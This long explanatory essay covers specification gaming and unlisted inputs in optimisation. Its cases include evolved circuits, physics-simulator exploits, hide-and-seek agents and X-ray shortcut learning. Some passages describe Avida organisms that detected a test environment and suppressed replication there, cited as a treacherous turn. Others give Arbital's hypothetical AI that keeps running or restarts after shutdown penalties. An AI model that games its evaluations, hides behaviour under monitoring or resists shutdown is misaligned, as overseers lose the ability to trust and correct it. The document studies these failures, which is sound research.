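Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, so the change in supply voltage must have been tiny. The circuits could run without the iron, because they worked again whenever the computer reloaded them. But they did not oscillate if the computer set the same switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggest that they needed some initial condition, such as a charge left in a particular place, which arose only when the switches closed in the original sequence. The genotype specified which switches were on but not the order in which the computer set them, so the solution depended on a detail of the loading program.

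The true oscillators were also hard to explain. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. They ruled out beat frequencies, in which two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency combine to produce a slow one. Thompson had found beats in an oscillator he evolved in simulation, where he could inspect every signal. Bird and Layzell then simulated their own circuits, including all the parasitic capacitance they expected (the unintended ability of wires and components to store charge), but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly contributed something the simulation lacked, but instruments could reach only the switches' connections, not their internal circuitry.

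Other laboratories had similar experiences. Jason Lohn, who led a group on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon of experiments in which researchers had accidentally powered the circuits through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often stopped many of the most promising circuits from working. Kuyucu (2010), in *Evolution of circuits in hardware and the evolvability of artificial development*, says that circuits evolved on real hardware are guaranteed to work, but that evolving digital circuits this way can cause reliability problems. Both can be true because a good score only shows that a circuit worked under the test conditions, which may include a bad wire or a warm soldering iron.

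### Can anyone list the inputs in advance?

Bird and Layzell argue from these results that a search in simulation can use only the interactions between a device and its environment that the designer fixed before the search began. To build the simulation, the designer must specify how each stimulus changes the state of the device's sensors, and must leave out whatever seems irrelevant so that the simulation runs fast enough to be usable. On a physical board, any disturbance that affects the circuit can become an input, and Bird and Layzell hold that the number of such disturbances is infinite. They compare this with the biologist Richard Lewontin's point that the world can be divided into ecological niches in infinitely many ways, and that only the presence of an organism shows which of them are real.

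Bird and colleagues explain the difference using Peter Cariani's classification of adaptive robots by which of their parts can change, and add an analogy of their own. A robot with fixed sensors can learn new responses to them, as a writer can form new words from a given alphabet, while a device that builds its own sensors adds letters to the alphabet. Their example of a robot with fixed sensors is the Khepera, a small research robot. Its standard model has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings, and no amount of learning will enable it to hear.

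As far as Bird and Layzell knew, only one earlier device had acquired a sensor that nobody had specified. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Because the threads conducted better than the solution, each new one changed where the current flowed. Pask rewarded the system by increasing its supply of current, which let it grow more threads but did not prescribe their shape. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution also affected the threads' growth. In about half a day, Pask trained a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew other systems that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

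Bird and Layzell attribute both results to three conditions: the device exists in the physical world, its parts have no fixed functions, and those parts are sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. However, Pask meant to produce an ear but did not know what form it would take, while Layzell did not want a radio receiver.

The argument about simulation is sound but limited, because a designer who fixes the inputs in the program may still not know everything the program permits. Software can have effects its author did not intend. Bird and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether a purely computational process can generate new basic elements of this kind.

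Bird and Layzell accept that constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but they point out that a constrained search also gives up the advantages of unconventional design, including new sensors. Roboticists have mostly accepted this loss. According to *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for evolving sensors in robots, evolving sensors still often means choosing a combination from a library that the designer supplies, and leaving out changes to the sensors themselves yields robots less well fitted to their environment than living organisms are.

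A simulation with few inputs can still yield behaviour that works in the real world. Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* sets out conditions under which a robot controller evolved in simulation should also work on a real robot. His simulations model only a small part of the robot and its surroundings. Layzell reports that they produced an eight-legged walker that avoids obstacles and a controller that recognises shapes, both very robust under noisy conditions. A designer who wants a dependable walker may therefore lose little by fixing the inputs, but doing so prevents the search from producing a sensor that nobody has thought of.

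Infinitely many disturbances can affect a search on physical hardware, but that does not by itself show that they are impossible to exclude. There are infinitely many radio signals, for example, yet a designer can refer to them all as radio waves below a certain strength. Layzell did not list all the inputs beforehand, but the experiments do not show that he needed to list them one by one to keep them out.

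### Bounding signals by quantity

An engineer can limit how strong a disturbance is without knowing what it is. A metal enclosure weakens radio waves from any source over a wide range of frequencies. A filter weakens rapid fluctuations in a power supply, whether they come from a soldering iron or a lift motor. A cap on voltage or current limits the energy available to every circuit the search might try.

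Layzell used a cap of this kind to protect the motherboard. Each switch could carry only about 25 milliamps (mA), and many possible circuits would join the power lines together and burn switches out. He considered having software reject such circuits, but there were so many that he thought it too risky to rely on listing them. An ordinary current limiter would not do either, because a harmless circuit can draw more than 25 mA in total while no single switch carries half of that. He relied on Ohm's law instead, by which current equals voltage divided by resistance. Each switch had a resistance above 50 ohms, and he arranged the supply so that any short circuit had to pass through at least two switches. At 2.5 volts, the current along such a path is at most

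2.5 / (50 + 50) = 0.025 amps, or 25 mA

Layzell could therefore conclude that no circuit would destroy the board, without examining any of the 10⁴²⁰ circuits. This property-level foresight took very little work, but it depends on several assumptions. The calculation treats the short circuit as a single path. If the current passed through one switch and then split between a route through one more switch and a route through two, the combined resistance could be as low as 83 ohms, and the first switch would carry 30 mA. The evolved circuits did use parallel routes to lower resistance. Layzell also ran his NOT-gate experiments at 2.8 volts, above his limit. He reports no damage, so the switches presumably had some margin. The limit protected only the switches, and he noted that some plug-in components might fail at much smaller currents.

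Bounding the signals that reach a circuit is harder, because a circuit can amplify them. Let *S* be the strongest outside signal at the board, *A* the factor by which a shield weakens it, *G* the factor by which the circuit amplifies what is left, and *T* the weakest output that the scoring equipment detects. The shield keeps the signal out of the score only if

*G* × *S* / *A* < *T*

Suppose *S* is 1 mV and the shield weakens it a hundredfold, to 0.01 mV. With a threshold of 10 mV, like that of Layzell's converter, the shield is enough for any circuit that amplifies the signal by a factor of less than 1,000. The designer chooses the shield and the threshold, but the amplification depends on which circuit the search finds, and Layzell's objective rewarded amplification. His receivers produced 10 to 50 mV, which met the threshold.

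A threshold of 100 mV would have excluded those receivers and kept the true oscillators. But it is chosen after seeing the results, and a later search might produce a stronger amplifier that exceeds it. It could also defeat the purpose of rewarding weak, noisy outputs at the start. A more reliable bound would have to be based on the most that any circuit in the search space can amplify. That maximum exists, because ten transistors cannot amplify without limit, but calculating it would require a trustworthy model of transistors in unusual arrangements. Bird and Layzell's simulation could not reproduce even their existing physical oscillators. A very slight disturbance can also change the behaviour of a circuit close to the boundary between oscillating and not oscillating, which may be why mains filtering did not protect the circuits from the soldering iron.

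A barrier also blocks only certain kinds of influence. A metal box that blocks radio waves still lets heat through, and Pask's dish would have needed separate protection against vibration, magnetism and changes in acidity. The designer therefore still has to list the kinds of physical influence that could matter, though not the individual signals. Physics limits how many kinds there are, so this list is much shorter than an inventory of everything in the laboratory, and an engineer can check it more thoroughly.

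The signal's source may also be inside the barrier or connected through it. The computer that set the switches and recorded the scores had to be wired to the board, and the NOT gate completed its circuit through a measuring instrument. A designer who shields a circuit must therefore consider every cable that enters the enclosure.

Limits on quantity are most reliable when the quantity itself does the harm, as when too much current burns out a switch. They are less reliable against signals that carry information, because a circuit can amplify and use even a very faint signal.

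### Unlisted inputs and outputs in computer hardware

Ordinary computers also carry signals that their designers had not listed, although in the best-known cases people found them by analysis rather than by evolutionary search. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to calculate can reveal a secret key. Three years later he, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that a device's power consumption can too. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that repeatedly accessing one row of cells in common memory chips could change the data in neighbouring rows. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of weaknesses through which timing differences inside a processor can expose data that a program has no permission to read. Processors with such weaknesses had been on sale for many years.

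## Evolution in software worlds

A search that runs entirely in software cannot exploit a soldering iron or a stray radio signal. The designer has written every rule of the simulated world, so everything that happens there follows from the program and its starting conditions, and anyone with unlimited time could derive it. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) quotes the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala, who put more trust in experiments on living systems: "Computers can give you only what you put in." Samuel had made almost the same point against Wiener.

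Programmers also put things into their software by accident. O'Neill describes the early years of Avida, a program by the physicist Chris Adami and his students in which short pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete. The team would leave it running overnight and find strange results in the morning, because a bug had changed the course of evolution. Adami said the hard part of the next five years was getting to know the system perfectly.

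### Three faults in simulated physics

Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows some of the best-known products of simulated evolution. His program evolved populations of several hundred creatures made of jointed blocks, selecting them for a task such as swimming. His web page also links to a reel of "bloopers", in which creatures score well by cheating.

According to Lehman and colleagues, some of the swimmers exploited an error in the way the simulator calculated motion. It first used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps. For each step of length *h*, the method computes

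new position = old position + *h* × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + *h* × old acceleration

Euler's method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step, so a part that should be slowing down travels slightly too far. For example, the energy of a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should never change, but each Euler step multiplies it by 1 + (2π*nh*)², where *n* is the number of bounces per second and *h* is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. At ten bounces a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold each second.

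Sims's simulator likewise worked well for ordinary motion but badly for fast motion. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the energy this created pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A separate bug let jumpers launch themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own parts together in a certain way. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The simulator he described in print in 1994 used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of its time steps. By then he thought evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding.

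Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, assuming that these would be more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robot energy that had no physical source. These robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

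Longer steps make this error much worse. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks 1 millimetre in a thousandth of a second and 10 millimetres in a hundredth. If the correcting force acts like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so it can return a hundred times the energy when the step is ten times as long. Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, changed the calculation of the time step and added damping where a body touched the ground.

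In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the equipment that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller varies the pressure on the drums to slow the aircraft. Feldt wanted it to stop quickly without too much strain on the pilot, the hook or the cable. He expected this to take many generations, but the search produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

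The fault was in the calculation of the force on the hook. A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number that is too large may roll over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. For example, the largest whole number that fits in 16 bits is 65,535, so a force of 65,536 units stored this way registers as zero. Feldt's controllers braked so hard that the simulator sometimes recorded no force, and therefore no strain. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but in the usual floating-point formats a number that grows too large becomes infinite, so the roll-over probably occurred where the program handled whole numbers.

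A programmer who examined the right line of code could have predicted any of these faults. Programmers already knew that Euler's method is inaccurate for fast motion and that stored numbers have a maximum. But each program had worked for the cases its author had in mind. To find the faults in advance, Sims, Cheney and Feldt would have had to check every line against every body or controller the search might try, including those no sensible engineer would build. Because evolutionary search can expose such faults, Feldt later proposed using it to find bugs and unusual behaviour in software.

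### Agents that learned to play hide-and-seek

A search can also surprise its designers without exploiting a numerical error. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, movable boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged fixed walls. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

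After that, every hider received 1 point at each moment when all the hiders were out of sight, and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Touching a box or a ramp did not affect the score. The agents trained by playing against one another, so each improvement by one team gave the other a new problem to solve. Six strategies appeared in this order.

| Strategy | Team | Approximate total of games played |
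|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a shelter from locked boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using a ramp to climb into the shelter | Seekers | 100 million |
| Moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" on a box to the shelter | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | After 380 million |

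The numbers are rough. In a separate test of how scale affects training, the standard model needed 132 million games to reach the fourth strategy.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, because locking the ramps appeared to take away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. They learned to bring a box to it, climb up and step onto the box, then grab the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because an agent could move itself even when it wasn't standing on the ground, and any object it had grabbed moved with it.

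The team had written both rules, and neither looks like a problem on its own. Anyone who considered them together with a locked ramp could have worked out box surfing in a few minutes. Nobody did, and the seekers took about 270 million more games to find it. Baker and colleagues then judged that this environment would probably produce no more than the six strategies, but they gave no proof and had earlier wrongly expected four. The sequence also depended on the set-up. With less randomness, fewer strategies appeared, and some hiders used boxes as movable shields instead of building shelters.

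Baker and colleagues gave a 10-point penalty to any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. They also list exploits in which hiders ran out of the environment behind boxes or agents took advantage of inaccuracies in the simulated physics. A penalty for leaving discourages escape, but it does not affect what agents do inside the square, where the box surfing took place.

Locking the ramps stopped the seekers carrying them to the shelter, but the seekers could still use them where they stood. Locking every box would have stopped the surfing completely, but it took longer. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking them all, which is probably why the hiders' average score kept falling even after they had learned this defence.

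### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Designers who try to block an unwanted solution can meet the same difficulty. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who had helped to write the program Avida, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. An organism in Avida is a loop of instructions that at first can only copy itself. If mutations let it perform a logical operation on numbers it is given, it receives extra processor time and so replicates faster.

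Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. At such rates, a lineage can succeed by replicating quickly or by having a genetic code that mutations seldom damage. He wanted to study only resistance to damage, so he needed to keep replication from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and let the others join the population.

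Discover magazine (2005) quotes Ofria on what he expected: "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation." According to Lehman and colleagues, replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time. The organisms had evolved to recognise those numbers and stop replicating, so they never measured as faster than their parents in the test. In the main population, where the numbers varied, they performed their tasks and replicated quickly.

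Organisms could evolve this behaviour without understanding that they were in a test. The system deleted mutants that replicated quickly in both environments. It kept those that happened to stop when they met the test numbers, however quickly they replicated elsewhere, and these outgrew the rest. Deletion depended only on how quickly an organism replicated in the test. As long as its replication rates in the two environments could differ, it did best by replicating slowly in the test and quickly outside it.

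*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) cites the case as a real example of a treacherous turn. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well in a controlled environment so that people will release it, and shows its real aims only when they can no longer stop it. Muehlhauser uses the term for any system that learns to detect monitoring and hides unwanted properties until the monitoring ends. Ofria's organisms fit that description if learning includes natural selection over many generations. They are weaker evidence for Bostrom's argument, which concerns an AI that understands its situation and plans ahead.

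The date of the experiment is uncertain. Muehlhauser traces it to research published in 2001, while Discover wrote in 2005 that it had happened "not long ago". In 2003 O'Neill quoted Ofria's colleague Richard Lenski on a similar design, which tested every mutation before allowing it into the population.

Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs at random, from the same distribution as those in the main population, so that organisms could no longer recognise the test by its numbers. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. The random inputs may have made this possible. For example, an organism that performs a task only when an input number is odd will perform it about half the time.

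Suppose that a task doubles an organism's replication rate and that a mutant performs it with probability one half. Half of such mutants perform the task during the test, and the system deletes them. The other half pass. In the main population each survivor performs the task half the time, so on average it replicates at

½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5

times the ordinary rate. Now compare 100 of these mutants with 100 ordinary organisms, each of which leaves an average of one descendant per generation. The test reduces the mutants to 50. One generation later they number 75, and after two generations about 112, which is already more than the ordinary organisms. After five generations there are about 380.

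The mutants lose half their number once, but they gain 50% in every generation. Descendants that mutate again have to take the test again, which slows the growth. Let *u* be the share of descendants with a new mutation, and suppose that half of these fail because the system compares them with a parent that passed at the ordinary rate. The lineage then multiplies in each generation by

1.5 × (1 − *u*/2)

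This is greater than 1 whenever *u* is less than two-thirds. On these assumptions, the test could have stopped the half-time performers only if at least two in every three descendants carried a new mutation. The organisms could no longer recognise the test once it was made more like the main population, but each test still sampled their behaviour only once.

Ofria's final patch tracked replication rates along each line of descent, without a separate test, and eliminated in real time any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked because an organism could benefit from a task only by replicating faster in the main population, and replicating faster now led to its removal. An organism that performed the task half the time could avoid removal while it replicated slowly, but replicating slowly gave it no advantage.

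Ofria could predict that no lineage would keep a gain in replication rate, whatever trick produced it, though he still could not predict what instructions the organisms would evolve. He could predict this because he knew exactly which quantity he wanted to hold constant, and because Avida let him measure it in every organism and act immediately. The same method would be less safe for a designer who can discover a failure only after it has done harm.

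### Nearest unblocked strategies

When a designer forbids an unwanted solution, the search often returns a similar one that the new rule does not cover. Writers on AI alignment call this the nearest unblocked strategy. Let *M* again be the set of options the optimiser can reach, and let π₀ be an unwanted option that scores highest on the objective *U*. The designer's patch excludes a set *B* that contains π₀, so the optimiser now returns the highest-scoring option in *M* outside *B*. The patch does not change how *U* scores the remaining options, so one that shares most of π₀'s features will probably score nearly as high.

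Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes tend to make it reappear somewhere else, and suggests two causes. The first is that some means are useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI can usually achieve more if nobody shuts it down. If its designers penalise it for deleting its shutdown code, it may keep the code and add a function that restarts it after a shutdown. If they penalise it for running again, it may build a separate system to continue its work.

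The second cause is that the designer has described a complicated goal too simply. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that is told to make people smile and proposes to do it with metal pins. Its designers redefine the goal in terms of the brain states that accompany smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes a genetic change that makes the body produce its own opiates. Each patch rules out one bad answer, but the revised goal still omits most of what the designers care about.

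Both sequences are thought experiments that Arbital uses to argue that a system which needed repeated patching at one level of capability will probably fail at a much higher one. The evolutionary experiments cannot settle this, because none of them kept the same patch while making the search far more powerful.

The argument also depends on three conditions. First, the search must score options by their results, so that a substitute can score well for the same reason as the original. Second, the domain must be rich. Tic-tac-toe is too simple, because a designer who forbids the centre square can inspect the other eight and see that none can substitute for it. Third, the designer must lack an exact statement of what they want. Chess fails this condition because, although nobody can list all the good moves, a program can detect checkmate exactly, so programmers do not have to keep patching their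 definition of winning.

Sims first tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk by rewarding average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, and some turned somersaults to travel further. A rigid creature 20 metres tall that topples over moves its centre of mass about 10 metres sideways, an average of 1 metre per second, without using a joint. Sims then switched off friction and muscle forces at the start of each trial until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and started scoring only after that. A creature that had already collapsed could not gain speed by falling, whatever tall shape it had started with.

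Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, had less success with a patch. He wanted creatures that jumped, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the successful creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that did not move. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as well. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and it kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot high into the air.

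Like the first exploit, the second turns a tall body into a high score. Krcah's patch stopped rewarding height that a creature had at the start, but it still rewarded height gained by turning upside down. Sims had already used a better measure for his own jumpers, the height of whichever part was lowest at the time. Under that measure, a static tower scores nothing and a toppling pole scores very little, because some part of the body is nearly always on the ground. The measure is close to a definition of jumping, but it still depends on a correct simulator, and it did not protect Sims from the collision bug that threw creatures into the air.

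William Punch and a group of physicists searched for new low-energy carbon structures, like the hollow cages known as buckyballs, and scored candidates with a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, for which the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this. The next run again produced excellent scores, this time by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Their model had presumably worked well for the arrangements they had tested, but the search could try arrangements that real carbon cannot form.

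Changing a game's rules to remove loopholes can create new ones. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed these swaps, but players had used them only in desperation. The tournament's directors made swaps slower from 1982. Lenat reported that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid making the fleet less agile.

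Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune needed only one patch in their study of why neural networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new. Simulated agents met a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous, and received a reward or punishment for eating each one. The researchers changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that each agent had to learn this during its lifetime. To their surprise, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what the agent could see.

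Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by eating after poison and refusing after food, without identifying any object. The researchers randomised the order and the exploit disappeared. If each object has an equal and independent chance of being food or poison, any rule that relies on the order alone is right only half the time. Randomising the order therefore also ruled out exploits of the order that the researchers had never considered.

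This guarantee depends on how the designer randomises. Suppose an experimenter shuffles a fixed set of ten foods and ten poisons. After one food appears, nine foods and ten poisons remain, so the next object is poison with probability 10/19, or about 53%. A network that kept count could therefore do slightly better than chance. Drawing each object independently removes this advantage.

### Learning from patches

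The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested a way to avoid adding patches endlessly. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the patches as examples and work out what its designers are trying to prevent, which is probably breaking any vase. He points out that even the first patch requires some learning, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light.

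None of the evolutionary experiments tried Armstrong's proposal. Sims, Krcah and Ofria each changed the score or the rules, and the search took the new version as given, with no mechanism for inferring the reason for the change. The failures of their patches are therefore not evidence against the proposal. Armstrong left open whether a set of example patches could be rich enough to imply most of the others people would want, and whether an AI might learn to manipulate the people who supply them.

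The proposal should work best where the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples. "Do not break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But Ellefsen's networks received rewards that fitted two rules, one about the objects and one about their order, and the search found the simpler one, which was about order. A system that learns from patches could likewise settle on a rule that fits all of them but is not the one its designers meant. Arbital's point about complicated goals also applies, because a few examples may not convey everything the designers value.

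### Why some patches held

Randomisation ended the exploit in Ellefsen's study but not in Ofria's. In Ellefsen's study, any exploit of the order needed a predictable sequence, and independent draws removed that predictability. Ofria's organisms had used the fixed inputs to recognise the test, but they only needed to be slower in the test than outside it, which could still happen by chance.

The patches that worked either removed something a whole family of exploits depended on or directly measured what the designer cared about. Sims's settling period removed the height from which creatures could fall, and his repairs to the simulator removed the sources of false energy. Ofria's last patch acted on replication in the main population, which he had wanted to control from the beginning. Krcah's patch failed because he replaced one indirect measure of jumping with another. Punch's colleagues forbade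 one impossible arrangement of atoms, but the model could still reward others.

This pattern rests on a handful of cases and is easier to see in hindsight. A researcher in Krcah's position could reasonably have believed that the height of the lowest block measured jumping directly. Cheney's patch does not fit the pattern neatly. It made it harder, but not impossible, for robots to sink into the ground, yet Lehman and colleagues report no further exploit. Saying that a patch worked means only that nobody reported a new exploit before the experiment ended, and a longer or more powerful search might have found one.

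Lehman and colleagues advise designers to expect to discover such failures one after another. They recommend looking for exploits as an adversary would, and regularly watching what simulated solutions do instead of relying on their scores. Krcah found his toppling poles by watching them, after their scores had looked like a great improvement in jumping. Watching would have helped Ofria less if he had watched only the test environment, because his fastest organisms did not replicate there.

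## X-ray classifiers that use signals radiologists cannot see

Sims, Krcah and Ofria could in principle have found every loophole in their simulated worlds by reading the code. A designer who trains a program on medical images cannot do this, because the images come from hospitals and contain traces of the patients, the machines and the habits of the staff. The designer knows the program's only input is a grid of pixels, but may not know what information the pixels carry.

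X-ray classifiers are usually convolutional neural networks, which turn an image into a probability, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A network's output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used a network with 6,963,081 of them. Training starts with images that people or software have labelled with a diagnosis. A training program measures the error in the network's output against each label and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many rounds, the designer tests the network on images held back from training. Training is therefore an optimising search through possible parameter settings for one that makes the error small. Any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the labels reduces the error,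 whether or not it has anything to do with disease.

The 2026 review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* defines shortcut learning as reliance on an accessible cue that does not represent the intended clinical relation. The model fails when the cue is removed, reversed or means something else in a new setting. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes often appear in X-rays labelled with the condition. A network can score well by detecting tubes, but it may then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

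### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Researchers usually score such classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai, 0.733 on those from the NIH and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

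The pooled score was higher because a model can partly sort pooled images by their origin. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get an AUC of 0.861 without examining the lungs. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each source. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

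To find out whether pneumonia models exploited this signal, the team drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Exactly 5% of each group had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied. In the most unequal group, 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had it, or the reverse. With Mount Sinai as the high-risk hospital, 990 of the 1,000 cases came from there, and 9,990 of the 19,000 patients without pneumonia came from NIH. Sorting by hospital alone would then give an AUC of

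½ × (990/1,000 + 9,990/19,000) ≈ 0.76

When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates differed, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The team had changed only the link between hospital and disease, so this is strong evidence that the models relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its 3,807 X-rays were labelled as pneumonia.

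A network also separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. The team learned afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted shades, so that air appeared white. Anyone who had compared a few images from each department could have noticed the inversion before the network used it.

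### Race recognition in X-rays and scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported a signal of patients' race that people could not find even when they looked for it. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The team trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections: MIMIC-CXR (53,073 patients), CheXpert (65,400) and one from Emory University (90,518). They also used smaller collections of chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck and hand.

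The AUC for Asian, Black and White patients was between 0.97 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from the collection used in training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two collections. Networks that distinguished only Black from White patients had an AUC of 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.87 and 0.90 on CT scans from two other sources, 0.91 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

The team then tested possible explanations. In some tests they tried to predict race from a suspected cause without the image. In others they removed the cause from the images or held it roughly constant.

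| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Body mass | Images, within groups of similar body mass | 0.92–0.99 |
| Breast density | Density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density | Density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | Images with no disease found | 0.91–0.95 |
| Disease | Training on images with equal disease distribution | 0.75 |
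| Bone density | Images with the brightest pixels dimmed | 0.95–0.96 |
| Several factors together | Age, sex, disease and body build, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |

Most of these factors explain little of the result. The 0.75 figure is harder to dismiss, and Gichoya and colleagues report it in a table but do not discuss it in the main text. Disease may supply part of the signal, or the balanced training set may have been smaller and harder to learn from. The bone test is also imperfect because, as the team acknowledged, some bone may have remained visible in the dimmed images.

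The researchers also could not locate the signal in any one part of the image. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, they divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square gave an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on the square. In the published version, covering the areas that heat maps marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

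Degrading the images weakened the signal but did not remove it. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels or more, and predictions were still better than chance at 4 × 4 pixels. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Networks performed well on images filtered to keep only broad shapes until the images were badly blurred. They also performed well on images filtered to keep only fine texture, even when the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

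A designer could at least try to shield the evolved radio's circuit from outside signals, but the X-ray classifiers received information about the patient's race in the pixels that the designer had deliberately supplied. Even reducing the image to sixteen numbers did not completely remove that information. Race was an unlisted input in the statistical sense, because the designer had listed only the image as an input.

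### Where the signal comes from

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in how hospitals take X-rays could explain their result, because networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still recognised patients' race. Networks trained on one collection of images also worked on others.

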